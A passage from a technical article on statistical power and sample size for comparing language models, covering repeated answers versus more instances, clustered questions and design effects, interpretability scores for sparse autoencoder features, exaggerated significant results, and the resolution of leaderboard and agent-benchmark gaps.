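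(ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K)/N = (Kω² + σ_A² + σ_B²)/M

This increases with K unless ω² is zero, so the best choice is K = 1, with every answer on a new instance. In the table for the running example, the total number of answers rises from 1,028 at K = 1 to 3,680 at K = 10.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways to use a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added questions first and, once they ran out, varied the wording of the prompt instead of repeating the same call.

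Many instances are expensive, however, because someone has to write and check them. Let c_i be the cost of one instance and c_a the cost of one answer from each model. A budget C pays for N = C/(c_i + Kc_a) instances, and the variance of the gap, with σ² = σ_A² + σ_B², is

(ω² + σ²/K)(c_i + Kc_a)/C = (ω²c_i + σ²c_a + Kω²c_a + σ²c_i/K)/C

Only the last two terms depend on K, and one rises as the other falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives ω²c_a = σ²c_i/K², so the best number of answers is

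K* = √( σ²c_i / (ω²c_a) )

Zhou and colleagues give the single-model version of this formula, which uses one model's instance and answer variance in place of ω² and σ².

In the running example, σ²/ω² is 2.5. If an instance costs ten times as much as a pair of answers, K* is 5. The comparison then takes 441 instances instead of 1,028 and costs 42% less in total. Three answers per instance would cost 6% more than five, and ten would cost 11% more, so the exact value of K is not critical.

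For two versions of a model with Wang's variance ratio of 36, K* is 6 even if an instance costs no more than a pair of answers. For one model's score on the programming benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used, the ratio is about 0.28, so repeating answers is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer.

The two rules apply to different situations. If a benchmark has unused instances, the evaluator should use them all before repeating any, because adding them takes little extra work. After that, repeating answers is the only way to reduce the noise further without writing new instances, and the evaluator can continue until the answer noise is small compared with ω².

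Collecting more answers for some instances than for others can work better than collecting the same number for each. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs of selected tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, its confidence intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%. Uniform sampling would need about twice as many outputs to achieve the same reduction. The intervals are for individual models' scores, so the benefit may differ for a paired gap.

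Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of all 500 SWE-bench tasks are needed to compare two agents. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point gap takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. These numbers include only answer noise, so they are correct for deciding which agent is better on those 500 tasks.

For a claim about future tasks, the variance also includes ω². If ω² were 0.094, as in the running example, the smallest detectable gap on 500 tasks would be about 4.3 points with 9 runs and 3.8 points with unlimited runs. For two versions of one model with Wang's ratio of standard errors, it would be 2.2 points with 9 runs, because the instance noise is so small.

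With enough answers per question, even a tiny difference between two models becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models that answer each of 100 true/false questions correctly 60% and 61% of the time. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is 7 points. Enough repeated answers make the 1-point gap certain, but the evaluator still has to decide whether it matters.

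A higher average may also not matter if users can combine answers. In another of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each question on any attempt, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the others, so A averages 10% and B averages 50%. But if a program can check answers, as with formal proofs, a user can ask A repeatedly and eventually solve everything, while B will never solve more than half. A comparison should therefore score the models the way people will use them, for instance on the best of ten checked attempts.

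### Groups of related instances

Treating repeated answers as separate observations produces the wrong error bars. When Zhou and colleagues treated GPT-4.1's 495 runs on 99 problems as 495 separate problems, the interval was 8.6 points wide. The correct width was 18.2 points for performance on new problems and 4.1 points for performance on those same 99.

The same problem arises when the instances themselves come in groups, such as several questions about one text or one question translated into several languages. The *intra-cluster correlation* (ICC) measures how related the members of a group are. For a paired comparison, it is the correlation between the paired differences D of two instances from the same group.

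Consider a group of m instances. The variance of the sum of their differences includes m variances of σ_D² each, plus a covariance of ICC × σ_D² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

Var(sum) = mσ_D² [1 + (m − 1)ICC]

For independent instances it would be mσ_D². The factor in brackets, the *design effect*, multiplies the required number of instances. It ranges from 1 at an ICC of 0, where the groups make no difference, to m at an ICC of 1, where each group counts as one instance. With ten questions per text and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the evaluator needs nearly twice as many questions.

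The formula also applies to repeated answers, with the answers to each problem forming a group. Zhou and colleagues found a median ICC of 0.744 with five runs, which gives a design effect of 3.98 and a standard error 1.99 times the naive one. In their resampling, the correct interval was a median of 2.05 times as wide as the pooled one.

Miller measured the effect of grouped questions on three benchmarks by comparing the standard error of a model's score with and without a correction for clustering. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the two standard errors.

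| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Corrected error / naive error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 9,622 | 588 texts | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM, school mathematics in several languages | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 texts | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides only about a third as much information about a model's average score.

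These ratios apply to a single model's scores. The ratio for the gap between two models can be smaller, because the difficulty a text poses to both models cancels in D. The only text effects left are those that differ between the models, as when A does unusually well on texts about sport. The evaluator should therefore calculate the ICC from the paired differences, not from either model's scores.

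To correct the standard error of a gap, the evaluator subtracts the average difference from each D, adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by N. This is equivalent to Miller's formula for clustered paired comparisons. If every instance in a test set appeared twice, each group's total would double, and the corrected standard error would be √2 times the naive one, the same as if the duplicates were removed.

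Planning requires an estimate of the ICC from earlier results or a pilot. Miller recommends drawing whole groups for a pilot, because questions drawn individually would include few pairs from the same group. If the test will average several answers to each question, the pilot should too, because averaging raises the ICC by reducing answer noise but not the variation between groups. In the running example, the ICC is 0.01 with one answer and 0.023 with five.

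A benchmark author can also choose how many questions to ask about each text. By the same algebra as for repeated answers, the best number is √((1 − ICC)/ICC × cost of a text/cost of a question). This is about nine when the ICC is 0.1 and a text costs as much as ten questions.

### Subjects as groups in MMLU-Pro

Kotawala applied the design effect to MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, which average 859 questions each. The table shows five of the nine pairs of neighbours in the top ten.

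| Pair | Gap | ICC of D | Design effect | N* without groups | N* with subjects as groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calme-3.2-78b and calme-3.1-78b | 1.18 points | 0.0004 | 1.37 | 1,697 | 2,327 |
| calme-3.1-78b and CalmeRys-78B-Orpo | 1.73 points | about 0 | 1.00 | 778 | 778 |
| calme-2.4-rys-78b and Reflection-70B | 6.61 points | 0.036 | 31.5 | 433 | 13,621 |
| Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz | 1.88 points | 0.0067 | 6.74 | 5,787 | 39,009 |
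| ultiima-72B-v1.5 and Qwen2.5-72B | 0.86 points | 0.0010 | 1.88 | 13,086 | 24,632 |

Even an ICC of 0.001 nearly doubles the number of questions needed, because the groups are so large. With the correction, the benchmark's 12,032 questions are too few for six of the nine model pairs, up from four.

The largest change is for calme-2.4-rys-78b and Reflection-70B. The gap between them averages 6.6 points, and an ICC of 0.036 means it varies across subjects with a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the gaps were normally distributed, Reflection-70B would be ahead in about three of the 14 subjects.

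The required 13,621 questions would have to come from about 16 subjects of the current size. Adding questions to the existing 14 subjects would not be enough, because at this ICC, questions from 14 subjects can never be equivalent to more than about 390 independent questions, and the comparison needs 433.

The lead of calme-2.4-rys-78b is still significant after the correction, at about 2.6 standard errors, but Reflection-70B's lead over Arcee-Blitz falls from 4.0 standard errors to about 1.6. The very small p-value that McNemar's test gives for the second pair therefore depends on treating the questions as independent.

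Fourteen groups are few for estimating an ICC. Kotawala checked the result by resampling the subjects 1,000 times, and five or six pairs had too few questions in 99.9% of the resamples. The count was also five or six when any single subject was left out. But for calme-2.4-rys-78b and Reflection-70B, the 12,032 questions were too few in only 55% of the resamples, so the result for that pair is very uncertain.

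The result also depends on how the questions are grouped. Random groups gave the original four pairs, as they should. Splitting each subject in half gave five, which probably understates the effect because the two halves are still related. Sorting the questions into four levels of difficulty gave all nine, but that grouping is hard to defend because Kotawala defined the levels by the same models' scores.

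A more basic objection is that MMLU-Pro's subjects may not be a sample at all. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the need to adjust for clustering depends on how the data came about. The correction is justified when researchers draw groups at random from a larger population and then sample within them, because the population contains groups that the sample lacks. The 588 texts in DROP fit this description reasonably well, since the benchmark could have used other texts. MMLU-Pro's subjects fit it less well, because they are a short list that the benchmark's makers chose.

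If a user cares about exactly those 14 subjects in those proportions, a new version of the test would have the same subjects but different questions. Variation across subjects in the gap between the models is then part of what the user wants to measure and adds no noise, so about 430 questions would be enough to compare calme-2.4-rys-78b and Reflection-70B. If the user wants to know which model is better at academic questions in general, including subjects the benchmark leaves out, the 14 subjects are a small sample and the larger number is closer to the truth. That number is still approximate, because the subjects were not chosen at random. Kotawala fairly presents the analysis as a test of sensitivity.

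*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits a statistical model to the scores of six language models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, with one random effect for each subject and another for each question. The standard error of a gap between two language models is 1.30 points, almost the same as the 1.28 from a paired test that ignores subjects. This doesn't show that subjects hardly matter, because the fitted model assumes that a subject raises or lowers every language model's score by the same amount, so the effect cancels in every gap. It has no term for one language model being better at law and another at physics, which is the variation that Kotawala measured. An evaluator who fits this kind of model and wants to generalise beyond the listed subjects should add a term for each combination of language model and subject.

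## Comparing methods that explain or score a network's features

Instances can also be parts of a neural network instead of test questions. Researchers who study the inside of language models rank methods for describing those parts by each method's average score over a sample of parts. The formula for N* works here too, but sampling is harder.

### Features and their scores

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *feature* is a direction in the space of these lists that ideally corresponds to one concept, and it "fires" when the activations point that way. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few directions in a large set. This set is called a dictionary and can hold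 millions of features.

Nobody can inspect that many features by hand, so language models do most of the work. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the usual pipeline. An *explainer* model reads 40 short excerpts in which a feature fires and writes a description of what they have in common, such as words for going back or returning. A *scorer* model then sees only the description and predicts the feature's behaviour on other excerpts. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's *automated interpretability score*. Four versions appear below:

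- *Simulation*: the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
- *Detection*: the scorer picks out the excerpts in which the feature fires.
- *Fuzzing*: the scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the description.
- *Purity*: the scorer rates how clearly each excerpt expresses the concept, and the score is high if the feature fires most strongly on the excerpts with high ratings.

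Here each instance is a feature with a graded score. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark for dictionaries, tests each feature on only 14 excerpts. The feature fires strongly in two, two more are sampled with a preference for strong activations, and ten are random. One wrong prediction lowers the feature's score by 7 points, so the score depends partly on which excerpts the evaluator drew. This excerpt noise plays the same role as answer noise in a question-answering test.

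### Paired and unpaired designs

Two explainers can describe the same features, and two scorers can grade the same descriptions. Each feature then gives a paired difference, so the evaluator can use the formula for N* directly.

Two dictionaries can rarely be scored on the same features, because feature 300 in one is unrelated to feature 300 in the other. Even dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point share only some of their features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, counted a feature as shared if the other dictionary contained a direction close to it, and found that between 44% and 68% of features were shared, depending on the model. An earlier study that they cite found 30%. An evaluator comparing two dictionaries therefore usually draws a separate random sample of features from each.

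Interpretability scores come on different scales, so it helps to measure the gap between two methods in standard deviations of the per-feature score. This *standardised difference* is not the same as the δ/σ_D of earlier sections, which divides by the standard deviation of the paired difference. If both methods' scores have the same spread, separate samples need (2 × 7.85) / (standardised difference)² features per method, and pairing multiplies this by 1 − ρ. The table gives the number of features needed for 80% power at α = 5%.

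| Standardised difference | Separate samples, per dictionary | Shared features, ρ = 0.1 | Shared features, ρ = 0.5 | Shared features, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 57 | 32 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 157 | 88 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 354 | 197 | 79 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,413 | 785 | 314 |

With 250 features per dictionary, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.25.

An evaluator could pair the features that two dictionaries share and leave the rest unpaired. If half of each sample consisted of matched features with ρ = 0.5, the number of features needed would fall from 393 to about 295. Dropping the unmatched features would reduce the number further, but the result would apply only to features that both dictionaries found. Choosing the most important features does not help either, because in GPT-2 an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal damaged the model most had no match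 in a second dictionary.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the paired design to compare its agent, DAFI, with an earlier one, SAGE, on the same 100 features. DAFI describes both what makes a feature fire and how the feature changes the model's output. On a test of whether the description predicts which prompts activate the feature, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE scored 78.3%. Scores between 0 and 1 with these averages can have standard deviations of at most 0.28 and 0.41. Even with that much spread, 100 shared features would be enough to detect a gap of about 10 points if the two agents' scores were correlated at ρ = 0.5, so the sample was large enough for a 13-point lead.

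The reported score is the harmonic mean of two averages, the share of matching prompts that activate the feature and the share of near misses that do not. It is not an average of per-feature scores, so the paired t-test does not apply, but a paired bootstrap that resamples features does.

Liu and colleagues also tried Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, but on only 25 features because it was expensive. Without a budget limit, it used 13.3 million tokens per feature, against 0.76 million for DAFI. It scored 94.0%, but the paper compares that score with DAFI's average over 100 features. Comparing the two on the same 25 features would be fairer, although a sample that small can only detect differences of at least about 0.56 standard deviations at ρ = 0.5.

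### How well the scores repeat

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature gets the same score twice. They used dictionaries for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. In one experiment they drew ten excerpts per feature at random from the 100 on which it fired most strongly, wrote a description and scored it, and did this five times. In another they gave the same ten excerpts to two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini.

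They report an intraclass correlation for each experiment, which here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 0 means that a feature's score doesn't help predict its next one. For two explainers with similar averages, the intraclass correlation is close to the ρ needed to plan a comparison. The last column of the table is calculated from this ρ and a standardised difference of 0.2.

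| Score | Model | Across random draws | Between two explainers | Shared features needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.57 | 170 |
| Simulation | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.44 | 222 |
| Detection | Pythia | 0.18 | 0.75 | 100 |
| Detection | Apertus | 0.07 | 0.85 | 61 |
| Fuzzing | Pythia | 0.35 | 0.30 | 277 |
| Fuzzing | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.13 | 342 |
| Purity | Pythia | −0.01 | 0.48 | 205 |
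| Purity | Apertus | −0.08 | 0.29 | 280 |

Simulation and purity scores barely repeat across draws. For one Pythia feature, the explainer produced nearly the same description in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test excerpts, not the descriptions.

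Part of the variation between draws is not ordinary sampling noise. On Pythia, the average simulation score over all features was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. With about 240 features, independent noise in each feature's score would have kept these averages within a few hundredths of each other, so something in each draw must have shifted most features together. The intraclass correlation counts this common shift as noise. Removing it, using the published averages and standard deviations, still leaves a low correlation between draws, roughly 0.12 for both simulation and purity on Pythia and below 0.05 on Apertus.

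As with answer noise, poor repeatability limits ρ. If two evaluators each draw their own excerpts and their scores repeat at only 0.1, ρ cannot exceed 0.1, and pairing reduces the number of features needed only from 393 to 354. Giving both evaluators the same excerpts removes much of this limit, because a lucky or unlucky draw then affects both scores. This is probably why the two explainers' simulation scores correlated at about 0.5, while scores from separate draws hardly correlated.

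On Apertus, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.709 on simulation over 256 features, and Gemini Flash averaged 0.672. The 0.037 gap is about 2.0 standard errors if the scores are treated as separate samples, which is at the edge of significance, but about 2.6 if they are paired. Pairing would help much less with fuzzing, although the estimates for fuzzing are very rough. On Pythia, the 95% interval for the correlation between explainers' fuzzing scores runs from −0.13 to 0.65.

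### More features or more excerpts

Suppose only a tenth of the variance in a score comes from lasting differences between features, and the rest from the excerpts. Doubling the number of features halves the variance of the average, while doubling the excerpts per feature lowers it by 45%. Adding excerpts usually takes less work, because each new feature needs its own excerpts and description. With ten times as many excerpts per feature, the variance of each score falls to 19% of what it was, so about 75 features per dictionary give the same precision as 393 did. The limit on ρ also rises, from 0.1 to 0.53.

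Describing a feature can use more tokens than any other part of the evaluation. DAFI uses 0.76 million tokens per feature, enough to process a great many test excerpts, so an evaluator of such a method should test each description thoroughly before describing more features.

If three quarters of the variance came from the features, doubling the excerpts would lower the total variance by only an eighth, so the budget would be better spent on more features.

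Picking out particular features by their scores requires more excerpts. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiment, the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as often as they would by chance.

### How many features current papers score

The table lists the numbers of features used in recent work and the smallest standardised difference detectable with each. *C²R* is a 2026 paper discussed below.

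| Study | Features | Design | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | 1,000 per dictionary | Separate samples | 0.13 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | About 250 per dictionary | Separate samples | 0.25 |
| *C²R* | 128 per dictionary | Separate samples | 0.35 |
| Liu and colleagues, main comparison | 100 | Paired, ρ = 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude Code | 25 | Paired, ρ = 0.5 | 0.56 |

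Many real differences between dictionaries are smaller than this. van der Ben and colleagues compared three types of dictionary on Pythia. The largest difference was between Matryoshka dictionaries, which learn features at several levels of detail, and standard ones. Matryoshka dictionaries trailed by 0.44 on simulation, a gap detectable with 82 features per dictionary. They trailed by 0.10 on purity, which would take 1,570 features to detect, and led by 0.01 on fuzzing, which would take about 157,000. On detection, the published averages put them ahead by about 0.19. Which type scores higher therefore depends on the score used, and the sample was large enough to confirm only the simulation gap.

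The paper's averages and standard deviations imply that some differences on Apertus are sizable, although the paper calls them all small. A third type, BatchTopK, led both of the others by about 0.7 on detection but trailed Matryoshka by almost 0.5 on simulation. These differences are large enough to detect.

*C²R* (2026) proposes a training method that discourages redundant features and compares five types of dictionary, using 15 test excerpts per feature. The new method's average score was 0.924, compared with 0.921 for BatchTopK, 0.920 for OrtSAE, 0.912 for Matryoshka and 0.876 for TopK. If the scorer's errors on the 15 excerpts are independent, those errors alone give per-feature scores a standard deviation of about 0.07. The smallest gap that two samples of 128 features can detect is then about 0.025. Even if the averages pool all four sparsity settings in the paper, for 512 features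 per method, the smallest detectable gap is about 0.012.

TopK is therefore clearly behind, but the order of the top three is mostly luck. Confirming a true gap of 0.003 would take about 8,000 features per dictionary. The paper claims only that its method does not significantly affect interpretability, which is reasonable as long as readers keep in mind that it could still change scores by a point or two.

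The researchers rescored everything with GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The five methods kept the same order, and GPT-5's scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94. This is good evidence that the order does not depend on the choice of scorer, but not that it would hold for another 128 features, because both scorers graded the same ones.

SAEBench's 1,000 features are enough to detect a difference of 0.2 but not one of 0.1. Karvonen and colleagues observe that it has been hard to find statistically significant differences between types of dictionary with this kind of evaluation, as expected if most true differences are below 0.1.

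### Errors that more features do not average out

A sample-size calculation assumes a fixed corpus, explainer and prompt, but changing them can move scores as much as changing the dictionary. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.71 on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, and 0.57 on computer code, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Some of this difference may be real, because a feature can be specific to one kind of text. But even between the Pile and C4, both mainly general text, the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped no more than expected by chance.

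A shift that affects both methods' scores equally leaves the gap between them unchanged, but the shifts are not always equal. Limiting descriptions to ten words lowered simulation and detection scores on Apertus but hardly changed them on Pythia. Fuzzing scores changed even when van der Ben and colleagues only reworded the descriptions, with intraclass correlations of 0.24 and 0.27. A comparison on 10,000 features with one corpus and one prompt would therefore be precise for that corpus and prompt but might be wrong for others.

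A broader conclusion requires repeating the comparison with several corpora, explainers and prompts, and checking whether the order holds. These choices act like the groups in the previous section, so four corpora give only four observations of how the gap varies between corpora, however many features each includes. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating at least the random draw of excerpts and reporting how well the scores agree. They used one scorer and one layer of each model, so their own evidence has similar limits.

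Sometimes the test is flawed because a scorer can do well without reading the explanation. Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features. In excerpts where the feature fires, the software marks only the tokens with strong activations, 1.9 on average. In the decoys it marks as many tokens as are active at all in a typical excerpt, which is 3.6. A rule that used the decoys' mark count but not the description was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over real excerpts and decoys, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the description. A second rule, which Chen fixed in advance and which did not use the decoys' mark count, scored 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

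With 500 features, sampling noise is too small to explain these gaps, and adding features would only make the estimate of the flawed score more precise. Xupeng Chen did not find that the flaw changes which dictionary or explainer scores higher, and the one published gap between dictionaries that could be rescored remained after the cue was removed. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score a rule can get on the same excerpts without reading the description.

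## What small evaluation sets can and cannot separate

In the running example (A at 65%, B at 60%, ρ = 0.3), detecting the gap with 80% power takes 1,028 instances. Many test sets used to rank models have a tenth of that or less. A set that small gives some information about which model is better, but much less than a published lead suggests.

### The running example on 100 instances

The variance of the paired difference is 0.327, so on 100 instances the standard error of the gap is √(0.327/100), or 5.7 points. The true gap of 5 points is 0.87 standard errors. Under a normal approximation, A comes out ahead about 81% of the time, counting a tie as half.

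For significance at the 5% level, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96 × 5.7 = 11.2 points, which happens about 14% of the time. Counting disagreements gives the same result. The models disagree on about 33 of the 100 instances, and on average A wins 19 of them and B wins 14. One model must win at least 23 of the 33 for the result to be significant.

An 81% chance of picking the better model is useful to someone who has to choose one today. But a test meant to support a published claim will probably not detect a difference between the models, and if it does, the measured lead will be wrong.

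### Exaggerated and wrong-direction results

The true gap is 5 points, but only observed gaps above about 11 points are significant, so every significant result in A's favour shows at least twice A's true lead. The average significant lead is 14 points. If seven research groups each ran this comparison on their own 100 instances, about one would get a significant result. If only that group published, readers would see a lead of about 14 points instead of 5.

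Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average significant estimate divided by the true effect the *exaggeration ratio*, or Type M (magnitude) error. Here it is 2.8. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant results that point in the wrong direction. On 100 instances, B wins significantly in about 0.2% of tests, so the Type S error rate is 1.6%.

The table shows how these quantities change with the number of instances.

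| Instances | A ahead | Power | Lead needed for significance | Average significant lead | Significant results that favour B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73% | 9% | 15.9 points | 19.5 points | 5% |
| 100 | 81% | 14% | 11.2 points | 14.1 points | 1.6% |
| 250 | 92% | 28% | 7.1 points | 9.3 points | 0.1% |
| 500 | 97% | 50% | 5.0 points | 7.1 points | Almost none |
| 1,028 | 99.7% | 80% | 3.5 points | 5.6 points | Almost none |

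Gelman and Carlin find that exaggerated estimates become a problem when power is below 50%, and estimates in the wrong direction when it is below 10%. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12.

A significant result is much more likely to favour the worse model when the true gap is small. If A were at 65% and B at 64%, a test on 100 instances would be significant about 5% of the time, hardly more often than if the models were equal. About 30% of those significant results would favour B, and the average lead among the significant results would be 13 times the true gap.

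Gelman and Carlin developed these ideas while examining a study of 2,972 people, which reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter (standard error 3.3 points, p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios had mostly found differences of about 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this design would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstate the difference eightfold. The sample was large by the standards of psychology, but far too small to measure a 1-point difference reliably.

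A reader of a model comparison can do the same calculation with the standard error of the gap and a plausible true gap from an outside source, such as the gap between the same models on larger benchmarks. If two models are usually 2 or 3 points apart, a statistically significant 14-point lead on 100 instances is mostly luck, unless the benchmark tests something unusual. Gelman and Carlin insist on outside information because the study's own estimate is the number in doubt.

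Statisticians disagree about how useful Type S and Type M error calculations are. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, reports with surprise that Gelman now sees them mainly as a rhetorical aid and would not use them in practice. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they don't help with designing studies or interpreting results, and that it is better to test against a minimum effect than against zero. For two models, that would mean declaring a winner only if the whole confidence interval for their score difference lies above, say, 1 point.

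Testing against a minimum gap makes sense for planning, and in the running example it takes about 1,600 instances. With only 100 instances, though, A's lead would have to exceed 12.2 points instead of 11.2 to be significant, so the significant results would be even more exaggerated. The exaggeration ratio is still a good way to judge a published result.

### Which leaderboard gaps are large enough

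Kotawala checked how often public leaderboards show gaps that their test sets are too small to support. The first analysis compared five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, on four tasks from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Comparing all ten pairs of models on each task gave 40 comparisons.

Kotawala calculated N* for each pair from its observed accuracies and correlation, and called the pair *resolved* if the test set had at least N* instances. Equivalently, a pair is resolved if its observed gap is at least 2.80 standard errors. The table groups the pairs by gap size.

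| Observed gap | Pairs | Unresolved | Median N* as a multiple of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 | 94 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

In total, 11 of the 40 pairs were unresolved, including every pair within 2 points. Every pair more than 5 points apart was resolved.

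These boundaries depend on the size of the test sets. Six of the seven model pairs within 2 points of each other came from ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 instances, and Winogrande, which has 1,267. Based on the disagreement counts, the smallest detectable gap for such pairs on these tasks is roughly 3 points. On Winogrande, only Mistral-7B-Instruct was correct on 121 instances and only Llama-3-8B was correct on 120. Confirming a gap that small would take about 2.4 million instances.

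The seventh pair is gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 instances. Gemma-7b scored 82.47% and Llama-3-8B scored 82.02%, a gap of 0.46 points. The gap is significant by the large-sample McNemar test (p = 0.049) but not by the exact test (p = 0.054), and the paired bootstrap interval includes zero. The pair is also unresolved because N* is 20,255, about twice the size of the test set. If the true gap were 0.46 points, a new set of 10,042 instances would give a significant result only about half the time.

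MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, and Kotawala found that four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten were unresolved. Grouping the questions by subject raises this to six. Here too, whether a pair is resolved depends on more than the size of the gap. Homer-Qwen2.5-72B and ultiima-72B-v1.5 are 0.91 points apart and resolved, while ultiima-72B-v1.5 and Qwen2.5-72B are 0.86 points apart and unresolved, mainly because the correlation is 0.90 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second.

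A gap that is unresolved by Kotawala's criterion can still be statistically significant. Ultiima-72B-v1.5 leads Qwen2.5-72B with p = 0.007, which is good evidence of a difference if the questions are independent, but the pair counts as unresolved because its gap is 2.7 standard errors and the criterion requires 2.8. Only three of the nine pairs fail an ordinary significance test. The criterion is strict. Even when a test set has exactly the size it requires for the true gap, the observed gap is below 2.80 standard errors half the time. The counts show that many displayed gaps are too small to rely on, but not that the models in each unresolved pair are equal.

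### The same problem in older fields

Researchers who compare search engines faced this problem long before language models. They score two systems on a set of *topics*, which are search requests with human judgments of which documents are relevant. In *Hypothesis Testing with Incomplete Relevance Judgments*, Carterette and Smucker (2007) calculated what a one-sided sign test, which counts the topics on which each system does better, could detect with the field's standard of 50 topics. A system must win at least 32 of the 50 for a significant result, and to have an 80% chance of doing so, it must be better on about 68% of all topics. In the running example, A wins only 57.6% of the disagreements, so the test would detect its advantage about 28% of the time with 50 disagreements.

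They checked the calculation on 110 real systems and 249 topics by drawing random subsets, and the observed power was slightly higher than predicted. They found that 192 topics with fewer than five relevance judgments each were as good as 25 topics with 166 judgments each, with 85% less work. As with repeated answers, adding instances was more efficient than measuring each one more precisely.

Card, Henderson and colleagues argued in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that comparisons in natural-language processing routinely have too little statistical power. The machine-translation comparisons that Wei and colleagues studied had the same problem. In nine of the ten language pairs that Microsoft tested most, the median gap between systems was smaller than the evaluations could reliably detect. For French to English, only about 2% of comparisons were significant, so nearly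 all the money was spent on comparisons that didn't identify a better system.

Wei and colleagues considered whether better statistics could solve this. A standard technique for reducing variance would usually help no more than collecting about 20% more judgments, but detecting the median gap would require at least doubling the number. They concluded that evaluators have to spend more or accept that some differences will stay unknown.

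### Agent benchmarks in late 2026

Benchmarks for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, are often smaller than the 500-instance sets in earlier sections because experts need a long time to write and check each task. The table below lists the size and top two models of six such benchmarks. The scores from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) are from 1 October 2026, and the SWE-bench Pro scores reported by Morph (2026) are from 14 September. The other scores come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page that also covers other benchmarks and includes models released up to late September. The size of Terminal-Bench's science set comes from Terminal-Bench itself.

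The last column uses Wang's rule of thumb, which amounts to ρ = 0.5, and assumes one attempt per task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Leader | Runner-up | Gap | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line work | 66 | Claude Opus 5.5, 64.8% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 61.8% | 3.0 | 16.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | GPT-6 Astra, 68.1% | Claude Opus 5.5, 63.3% | 4.8 | 15.9 |
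| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Claude Opus 5.5, 87.6% | GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% | 0.4 | 9.8 |
| MBABench 2.0, financial spreadsheets | 101 | GPT-6 Astra, 15.8% | Claude Fable 5.1, 7.9% | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0, computer use | 108 | Claude Opus 5, 44.3% | Muse Spark 1.3, 39.3% | 5.1 | 13.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (public set), software engineering | 731 | Muse Spark 1.1, 61.5% | GPT-5.4, 59.1% | 2.4 | 5.1 |

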